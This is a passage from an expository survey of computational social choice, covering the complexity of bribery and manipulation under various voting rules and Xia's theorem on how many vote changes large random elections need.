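| Row 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

For 2, 2, 8 and 8, the answer is no, because two columns would each need a 1 from both rows, and each row has only one 1.

Each column of the puzzle represents a rival in the election, and each row represents a manipulator's ballot. Both manipulators rank their favourite first. Given the fixed votes, four rivals have room for 3, 4, 6 and 7 more points before they overtake the favourite. Another rival has no room and must come last on both ballots, while a weak candidate can safely take second place on both. The places in between are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, so the two ballots together give the four rivals 20 points. This equals their total room, so the manipulators succeed only if each rival receives exactly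 as many points as it has room for. Deciding whether the coalition minimum is at most two is therefore as hard as the puzzle.

Davies and colleagues also examined two rules that eliminate candidates by their Borda scores. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest score and recounts, while Nanson's removes everyone below the average score. Manipulation is NP-complete for both rules, even with a single manipulator. In 2011, Rivest and colleagues listed the complexity of computing the margin under these rules as an open question.

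### Approximating the coalition minimum

In experiments, the smallest coalition of manipulators has not been hard to find, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Davies and colleagues tested fast heuristics that try to use as few manipulators as possible. For Borda, the heuristics found an optimal manipulation in 99% of cases, and Davies and colleagues concluded that computational complexity may be only a weak barrier to manipulation in practice. The heuristics did significantly worse for Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, where a ballot affects the order of elimination as well as the scores.

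Xia notes that other researchers have developed approximation algorithms for the minimum coalition size under scoring rules and maximin. For the destructive form, the bounds that link this minimum to the margin also allow an approximation of either one to be converted into an approximation of the other. Under instant-runoff voting, for example, if adding a set of ballots makes the winner lose, that set gives an upper limit on the margin.

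*New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* (2017) takes the number of manipulators as given and approximately minimises the highest score among the rivals. For Borda with weighted votes, the resulting score exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times *W*√(*m* log *m*), where *W* is the sum of the weights and *m* is the number of candidates. The highest score is at least proportional to *Wm*, so the relative error shrinks as *m* grows. This does not guarantee a successful manipulation, because a small excess can still leave a rival ahead. But it avoids having to decide how much weight each extra manipulator would have, which is necessary when minimising the number of manipulators in weighted elections.

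### Voters with weights and prices

A vote of weight 5 counts as five identical votes that cannot be split. Shareholders have weighted votes, and American states in effect have them in the Electoral College. A voter's price is what the briber must pay to change that vote, and the briber's total spending may not exceed a budget. OPT-BRIBERY is the special case in which all weights and prices are 1.

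With both weights and prices, bribery is hard even under plurality with two candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this by a reduction from partition. Take the numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 8, and turn each of them into a voter whose weight and price both equal that number:

| Voter | Weight | Price | Present vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | *c* |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | *c* |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | *c* |
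| 4 | 1 | 1 | *c* |

The briber has a budget of 4 and wants *p* to be at least a co-winner, which requires half of the total weight, or 4. Each unit of weight costs one unit of money, so the briber has to spend the whole budget, which is possible exactly when some of the numbers add up to 4. Here the briber can buy voters 1 and 4, or voters 2 and 3, and either choice splits the list into two parts with equal sums.

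With 5, 1, 1 and 1, which also add up to 8, the briber could buy at most the three small voters, giving *p* a weight of 3 against 5. The list has no equal split, so the bribery fails. The same construction turns any list with an even sum into an election, so a fast method for this kind of bribery would also solve partition. If *p* has to win alone, the construction needs only one more voter, of weight 1, who already supports *p*.

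Plurality remains easy if voters have only weights or only prices, although simply bribing the heaviest or cheapest voters can fail. Suppose *a* has two voters of weight 4, *b* has one of weight 5 and *p* has one of weight 2. If the briber wins over the heaviest voter, *p* has 7 but *a* still has 8. If the briber instead wins over one of *a*'s voters, *p* wins with 6, against 5 for *b* and 4 for *a*.

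The method that works fixes a ceiling for the rivals' totals. For each rival above the ceiling, it takes the heaviest votes, or the cheapest if voters have prices, until the rival is no longer above it. If *p* is still below the ceiling, it takes the heaviest or cheapest of the remaining votes. In the example, a ceiling of 5 leads to the right vote. The method tries every useful ceiling, and there are few of them. With prices only, the ceiling is a number of votes between 0 and *n*. With weights only, the method need only try the totals a rival can have after losing some of their heaviest voters.

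This fails when voters have both weights and prices. Suppose *c* has two voters, one whose weight and price are both 10 and one whose weight and price are both 7, and *p* has none. With a ceiling of 10, the cheapest way to bring *c* down to it is to buy the voter who costs 7. But *p* then has only 7 to *c*'s 10, so the briber must also buy the other voter, for a total of 17. Buying only the voter who costs 10 would have been enough.

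Even the combined problem is hard only if both the weights and the prices can be large. If either is small, a knapsack-style algorithm solves it in polynomial time by building a table of the best result for each possible total. Faliszewski and colleagues observe that voters set their own prices and may well keep them low, which would make bribery easy. Faliszewski later used the same method to find, in polynomial time, a bribery whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the lowest.

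### Which scoring rules are hard

For scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues found the exact line between easy and hard cases:

| Differences between voters | Bribery is in P for | Bribery is NP-complete for |
|---|---|---|
| None | every scoring rule | – |
| Prices only | every scoring rule | – |
| Weights only | plurality and its equivalents | every other rule, except the trivial one |
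| Weights and prices | only the trivial rule | every other rule |

The trivial rule gives the same number of points for every place, so all the candidates always tie. A rule is equivalent to plurality if all places below the top one earn the same number of points. Theorems like these, in which every case is either in P or NP-complete, are called dichotomy theorems. They do not conflict with the hardness results for Borda and 3-approval with voters of equal weight and price, because those results hold only when the number of candidates can grow.

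Prices make less difference than weights because bribed voters are interchangeable once the briber has paid them. The briber only needs to decide how many voters with each ranking to buy, starting with the cheapest, and how many new ballots of each kind to fill in. With a fixed number of candidates, an algorithm can try every combination in polynomial time, just as when all voters charge the same.

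A weighted voter keeps the same weight after the bribe, so it matters who casts which new ballot. Negative bribery under plurality, in which the briber may not ask anyone to vote for *p*, isolates this effect. Suppose one voter of weight 4 supports *p*, and voters of weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 support a rival. The briber can only help *p* by moving some of the rival's weight to a third candidate. If less than 4 moves, the rival stays ahead of *p*, and if more than 4 moves, the third candidate overtakes *p*. The briber must therefore split the rival's weights exactly in half, and the problem is NP-complete even when the briber may change every vote. With prices instead of weights, negative bribery is in P, because the briber can move the cheapest votes one at a time.

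Weights also make manipulation harder. In 2007 Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra proved that weighted manipulation under a scoring rule is in P if all places below the top one earn the same number of points, and NP-complete otherwise. Manipulation is a case of bribery in which the manipulators are free, all other voters have a positive price, and the budget is 0, so this result gives most of the last row of the table. The partition proof covers the remaining rules, which are plurality and its equivalents.

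When voters have weights but no prices, Faliszewski and colleagues needed another way to make a briber choose the manipulators. They start from elections in which each manipulator weighs at least twice as much as any other voter. The manipulators' placeholder ballots rank *p* last, and the briber may change as many votes as there are manipulators. Suppose first place earns *s* points and last place none. Changing an ordinary voter of weight *w* improves *p*'s position against a rival by at most 2*sw*, since *p* can gain *s* points per unit of weight and the rival can lose as many. Moving *p* from last to first place on a manipulator's ballot improves it by at least 2*sw*, since *p* gains *s* points per unit of weight and the manipulator weighs at least 2*w*. The briber therefore never does worse by bribing a manipulator instead of an ordinary voter.

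The remaining step is to show that manipulation is still hard when the manipulators are so heavy. An ordinary voter who is too heavy can be split into several lighter ones with the same ranking, which leaves every score unchanged. The proof keeps the number of pieces small by using a version of the partition problem in which no number is tiny compared with the total.

The hardness again depends on large weights. If the weights are small, bribery is in P for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates, even when voters have prices. An algorithm can try every way to divide the weight behind each old ranking among the new rankings, using a table to find the cheapest way to achieve each division.

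For other rules, too, weights can make problems hard with very few candidates. Dey and colleagues found that a briber who can change only vulnerable votes, at no cost, faces an NP-complete problem with three candidates under instant-runoff voting and plurality with runoff, and with four under maximin, Copeland and Bucklin. Davies and colleagues showed that weighted coalitional manipulation is NP-hard with three candidates under Baldwin's rule and with four under Nanson's. Under Schulze's rule, however, manipulators with any weights can find their best votes in polynomial time with any number of candidates, if co-winners count as winners.

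## How many changes a large random election needs

The methods described so far start from votes already cast. Xia's 2012 paper, which defined OPT-BRIBERY, also shows how large the minimum usually is when the votes are random.

### Two candidates and a million voters

Suppose *n* = 1,000,000 voters each choose between A and B by independently tossing a fair coin. Each vote moves A's lead over B up or down by one, so by the central limit theorem the lead closely follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation √*n*, which is 1,000 votes here. With 95% probability, neither candidate leads by more than about 1,960 votes. Changing one vote from the winner to the loser reduces the lead by two, so in that case about 980 changes are enough for the loser to win.

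Now suppose each voter chooses A with probability 51%. A's expected lead is 20,000 votes, and the standard deviation is still about 1,000. B therefore needs about 10,000 changes, and with 95% probability the number is between 9,000 and 11,000.

| Voters | Even split: enough for the loser with 95% probability | 51–49 split: half of A's expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 980 | 10,000 |
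| 100,000,000 | 9,800 | 1,000,000 |

The number of changes is of order √*n* for an even split and of order *n* for a 51–49 split, where *n* is the number of voters. Making the electorate 100 times as large therefore multiplies the number of changes by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The two numbers are almost the same with 10,000 voters and differ clearly only in larger elections.

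### The four cases

Xia proved that almost all common voting rules leave few other possibilities. Fix the candidates, and suppose that each of *n* voters independently draws a ranking from the same probability distribution. In large elections, the minimum then almost always falls into one of four cases:

- it is 0, because the briber's goal already holds;
- it is of order √*n*;
- it is of order *n*;
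- it is infinite, because no number of changes achieves the goal.

More precisely, for every ε above 0 there is a number β such that, once *n* is large enough, the minimum is 0, between √*n*/β and β√*n*, between *n*/β and β*n*, or infinite with a probability of more than 1 − ε. This holds for the constructive minimum, the destructive minimum and the margin of victory.

If ε is small, β may have to be large. In the coin-toss election with a million voters, β = 100 gives a range of 10 to 100,000 changes, and the loser's minimum falls in this range with probability about 98%. The range has to start so low because the winner leads by fewer than 20 votes in about 1.6% of these elections.

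Several cases can occur under the same distribution. Suppose a million voters draw their rankings with these probabilities, and instant-runoff voting decides the winner:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 20% |
| A > C > B | 20% |
| B > C > A | 25% |
| B > A > C | 5% |
| C > A > B | 15% |
| C > B > A | 15% |

A has about 400,000 first places, and B and C have about 300,000 each. If C is eliminated first, A beats B by about 55% to 45%. If B is eliminated first, C beats A by about the same margin. A and C therefore each win about half of the time, and whichever of them loses could win if the order of B and C in the first round were reversed. With 95% probability, this takes at most about 760 changes, so the constructive minimums for A and C are either 0 or of order √*n*. B needs about 50,000 changes to beat A in the last round, or about 67,000 to put A last in the first round,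 so B's minimum is of order *n*.

### Generalized scoring rules

The theorem covers integer generalized scoring rules, a class that grew out of work by Xia and Vincent Conitzer in 2008. Such a rule turns every vote into a list of whole numbers, called components, and adds up the lists. The winner depends only on how the totals rank, including ties. In an ordinary scoring rule, each candidate has one component.

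Instant-runoff voting needs more. For every group of candidates who might already be out, and every candidate who would still be in, one component counts the voters who prefer that candidate to the others still in. In the eleven-vote election between Peter, Paul and James, the totals are:

| Already out | Peter | Paul | James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| James | 6 | 5 | – |
| Paul | 6 | – | 5 |
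| Peter | – | 9 | 2 |

(Three more components cover the cases in which only one candidate is left, and each totals 11.) James has the smallest total in the first row, so he is eliminated, and the next step uses the row where James is out. Peter's total there is larger than Paul's, so Peter wins. Finding the winner this way takes only comparisons between totals, so instant-runoff voting belongs to the class. With *m* candidates it has *m* × 2^(*m* − 1) components, which is 12 for three candidates and 5,120 for ten.

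Generalized scoring rules also include approval voting, plurality with runoff, Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs, Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule. Every generalized scoring rule is homogeneous, meaning that replacing each vote with the same number of copies does not change the winner. Dodgson's rule is not homogeneous, so it is not a generalized scoring rule.

### Changes as vectors

Xia calls each way of interfering with the votes a vote operation and describes it by its effect on the totals. Changing a vote from one ranking to another subtracts the old ranking's list and adds the new one's. For example, if a Peter > Paul > James voter switches to Paul > Peter > James, Peter loses one and Paul gains one in the first two rows of the table, and the other totals stay the same. With James out, Paul now leads Peter 6 to 5, so Paul wins.

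Adding a vote adds its list, and deleting a vote subtracts it. The theorem therefore also applies to the coalition minimum and to control by adding or deleting votes. It does not apply to interference that changes the candidates or the voting procedure.

For any given order of the totals, an integer program finds the smallest number of operations that produces it. Its variables are the number of times each operation is used, and its constraints require the operations to close or reverse certain gaps between totals. The constructive minimum is the smallest of these numbers among all orders in which the favoured candidate wins. Counting ties, three totals have 13 possible orders and twelve have about 28 billion, so the programs are useful for the proof but impractical for computing the minimum.

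### From gaps to numbers of changes

The difference between two totals is a sum of *n* independent random terms, one for each voter, like the lead in the coin-toss election. If the two totals have the same expected value, the difference is very likely of order √*n*, and Xia calls the pair "almost tied". Otherwise, the difference is of order *n*, and the pair is far apart. In the instant-runoff example with A, B and C, B and C are almost tied in first-place votes, and A is far ahead of both.

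The second half of the proof shows that closing a gap takes a number of operations of the same order as the gap. It cannot take fewer, because each operation changes a gap by at most a fixed amount. Xia shows that it need not take more by using a 1986 theorem by William Cook and colleagues about how sensitive integer programs are to their constants. If the available operations stay the same and only the gaps vary between elections, then whenever the program has a solution, it has one whose size is at most a fixed multiple of the largest gap. This rules out the possibility that the need for whole numbers forces a briber to use far more operations than the gaps would otherwise require.

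This gives four cases for the minimum number of changes needed to make a favoured candidate *c* win. If *c* is already winning, the minimum is 0. If *c* can win by reordering only almost tied pairs, the minimum is of order √*n*. If every order that elects *c* reverses a pair that is far apart, the minimum is of order *n*. If the operations cannot produce any order that elects *c*, the minimum is infinite.

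In the √*n* case, one must also check that the operations do not reverse a pair that is far apart. Suppose a plan has at most 10√*n* operations, each operation changes a gap by at most 2, and the large gaps are at least *n*/10. The plan then changes each large gap by at most 20√*n*, which is less than *n*/10 if there are more than 40,000 voters.

The argument is simpler for ordinary scoring rules, where each total belongs to one candidate. Under instant-runoff voting, a near-tie between B and C can decide whether A or C wins, so the close totals do not immediately show who is close to winning. A briber may also have to make two totals exactly equal. Such ties are rare in a large random election, but the integer programs allow for them.

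Xia states the theorem for every distribution, but it needs one more condition. Suppose that every voter ranks C last and tosses a coin to decide whether A or B comes first. Under veto, A and B always have *n* points each, and A wins the tie alphabetically. If a single voter moves A to last place, B wins. B's constructive minimum is therefore 1 for any number of voters, which fits none of the four cases. Requiring every ranking to have a positive probability removes this problem. If two totals then have the same expected value, either the difference between them varies randomly or every possible ranking adds the same amount to both. In the second case, no change of votes can separate them.

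### When votes run out

The integer programs don't limit how many times an operation can replace a given ranking, but a briber can only change votes that exist. The minimum for vote operations is therefore a lower bound on the minimum for bribery, and Xia has to show that the four cases also hold for bribery.

If the lower bound is 0 or infinite, the minimum for bribery is the same. If it is of order √*n*, so is the minimum for bribery, because a large election has enough votes of every kind. Among a million voters, even a ranking with a probability of 5% appears about 50,000 times, while √*n* is 1,000. If the lower bound is of order *n*, the briber may run out of one kind of vote and need a plan that changes more votes. But no plan can change more than *n* votes, so the minimum for bribery is still of order *n*, or infinite if even changing all the votes would fail.

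### A rule outside the theorem

Xia also gives a rule for which the theorem fails. There are two candidates, and B wins only with a lead of at least *n*^γ votes, where γ is a fixed number between ½ and 1. Otherwise A wins. If voters toss fair coins and γ is 0.75, A almost always wins, and B needs about half of the required lead in changed votes:

| Voters | Lead B must have | Changes needed, about | As a multiple of √*n* | As a share of all votes |
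|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 15,800 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The number of changes grows faster than √*n* but more slowly than *n*, so it fits none of the four cases. Since the rule treats all voters alike, the theorem does not extend to every such rule.

The rule is not a generalized scoring rule because it is not homogeneous. With 16 voters, B must lead by 8 to win, so B does not win with 11 votes to 5. With 16 copies of every ballot, B leads by 96 and needs a lead of only 64, so B wins. Xia calls such rules "quite artificial".

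If γ is below ½, the required lead is small compared with the random variation in the votes, so the minimum is again 0 or of order √*n* with high probability.

### How likely each case is

The theorem does not determine how often each case occurs. If every ranking is equally likely, the destructive minimum against a given candidate is 0 with probability about (*m* − 1)/*m* under common rules, so the constructive minimum is 0 with probability about 1/*m*. When either minimum is not 0, it is nearly always of order √*n*, because the candidates are tied in expectation.

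*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) gives an argument that yields numerical bounds on the smallest number of changes that would elect a candidate *c*. Changing one vote alters this number by at most one, and a standard inequality then implies that it rarely differs from its average by more than a few times √*n*. If *c* wins a third of all random elections, the number is 0 in a third of them, so its average is also at most a small multiple of √*n*. For a million voters and three candidates with equal chances, the paper's inequalities imply that about 2,800 changes are enough to elect any candidate the briber chooses, with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any voting rule under which each candidate wins about a third of the time.

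A briber who has to work with a group of voters chosen in advance may need a much larger group, because its members may not have the rankings that need to change. For the same election, a formula from Mossel and colleagues gives about 464,000 voters as a group size that guarantees success. This is only an upper bound, but it shows how large the constants in such results can be.

They also proved that for generalized scoring rules, the probability that *c*√*n* changes can alter the result rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as *c* grows. In the coin-toss election with a million voters, the probability is 16% for 100 changes, 68% for 500 and 95% for 1,000.

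Xia (2022) showed in *The Impact of a Coalition* that if there are at least three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, the probability that *B* changes can alter the result among *n* voters is of order *B*/√*n* until *B* reaches about √*n*. The same small number of changes is therefore about a tenth as likely to matter in an electorate 100 times as large. This holds for scoring rules, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin and Copeland. Xia also showed that if the expected result is not close to a tie, the probability falls exponentially as the electorate grows. In the 51–49 election with a million voters, the chance that candidate B could win with 1,000 changes is about 10⁻⁷².

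The order *B*/√*n* also applies to willing coalitions, whose members all prefer the new winner. For a single willing voter under instant-runoff voting and most scoring rules, the new result raises the best lower bound from order 1/*n*⁶⁷ to order 1/√*n*. For a million voters, these are 10⁻⁴⁰² and one in a thousand.

A willing coalition is much less likely to be able to elect the candidate who came last than just to change the winner. For scoring rules other than veto, Xia finds that the probability of being able to elect the last candidate is of order (*B*/√*n*)^(*m* − 1). With four candidates and a coalition a tenth the size of √*n*, this expression is one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for changing the winner. The last candidate can catch up only if all the candidates have nearly equal scores, which requires *m* − 1 near-ties at once.

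The same paper relaxes the assumption that voters act independently and draw from one distribution. One adversary assigns each voter a distribution from a given set, the voters draw their votes, and a second adversary may then alter a fixed share of them. Both adversaries represent the worst case and are separate from the briber. If some average of the distributions in the set makes all rankings equally likely, the first adversary alone leaves the order *B*/√*n* unchanged. With the second adversary, even one further change can alter the result with a probability that does not shrink as *n* grows. For example, a second adversary who can alter 1% of a million votes can change 10,000 of them, far more than it takes to turn most coin-toss elections into a near-tie.

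*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) studies random changes to fixed votes. The problem is to compute how likely a given number of random changes to the approvals is to alter the winning committee. Random changes are much less effective than well-chosen ones. If A leads B by 5,050 votes to 4,950, a briber can make B win by changing 51 votes. If 51 random voters switch sides instead, B wins only if all of them had supported A, which has a chance below one in a trillion.

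### Does hardness protect elections?

A briber might give up if planning the bribery takes too much computation. Schierreich (2024) calls this protection a "complexity shield" in *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era*. The NP-completeness proofs for rules such as instant-runoff voting and Copeland support the idea. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) found that bribery is hard even in several special cases, and concluded that it "may be infeasible in practice".

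Xia takes the four-case theorem as evidence that computational complexity may be only a weak barrier to bribery, because a briber can learn something about how many votes to buy without doing any computation or even looking at the votes.

Experiments gave similar results. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that under instant-runoff voting, a coalition of about √*n* voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half of the time. The probability rose smoothly with the size of the coalition, and no more steeply in larger elections. Smooth transitions are more typical of easy computational problems, while the hardest cases of many problems lie where the answer switches abruptly from no to yes. This is a pattern, however, and not a theorem. Walsh (2010) concluded in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* that such results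 increase the doubt about whether complexity is any sort of barrier.

The four-case theorem applies to a fixed number of candidates, while the hardness proofs for voters of equal weight need that number to grow. This limits what the theorem shows about computation. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) points out that a single manipulator never faces a hard problem when the number of candidates is fixed, because there is only a fixed number of ballots to try. The theorem and the hardness proofs therefore don't refute each other.

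The number of candidates, *m*, can also affect the margin itself. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) proves that, for a certain family of elections with successive eliminations, changing the winner requires changing at least (*m* − 3)²/64 rankings. This bound is 100 with 83 candidates, but it is a constant in any theorem that fixes *m*.

Xia does not know how large β is, or how many voters an election needs before the four cases describe it well. A single election does not belong to any one of the cases. In the 2010 Oakland mayoral election, the margin was 1,013 among 122,268 ballots, which is about 2.9 times √*n* and also 0.8% of *n*. These descriptions differ only in what they imply for a larger electorate.

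Real voters also follow the same news and talk to each other. Suppose one event, as likely to favour A as B, shifts every voter's probability of choosing A to either 51% or 49%. Before we know which way the event goes, each voter is still equally likely to choose A or B, but in a million-voter election the winner leads by about 20,000 votes. About 10,000 votes must then change to alter the result, instead of a few hundred.

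Mossel and colleagues defend studying such simple distributions even though they do not describe all real elections. A claim that a rule is hard to manipulate on average for every reasonably varied distribution of votes also covers the simple ones, so it is false if manipulation is easy under those.

A briber who knows the minimum number of changes does not necessarily know which votes to change, but a simple plan may work if the briber can change more votes than the minimum. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) describes a result of Xia and Conitzer about manipulators under a large class of voting rules. If all rankings are equally likely and the coalition of manipulators grows somewhat faster than √*n*, a simple greedy method elects any candidate with probability close to 1.

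Defenders of worst-case analysis point out that evidence that a problem is often easy also has limits. Faliszewski and colleagues argued in 2008 that researchers must prove a problem hard in the worst case before they can show that it is often hard. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem can be wrong on only polynomially many inputs of each length.

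This still allows a method to be right on almost all inputs. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that some NP-complete problems have fast methods that fail on only about 2^√*n* of the 2^*n* inputs of length *n*. For inputs of 1,000 bits, that is about three billion failures, or less than 10⁻²⁹⁰ of all inputs. Nobody has shown that bribery problems have such methods, and a low failure rate across all inputs is weak evidence of how often a method would fail on the elections people actually hold.

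Schierreich also raises the possibility that quantum computers could weaken the protection, and so calls for hardness proofs that hold for them too. Grover's algorithm searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. There are roughly 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 voters out of 100, so searching them would take about 23 billion steps. The number of steps would still grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so this speed-up alone would not make bribery easy in the worst case.

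Xia suggests looking for other protections against bribery, such as voting rules that use randomness, elections with several rounds, or limits on what a briber can learn about other people's votes.
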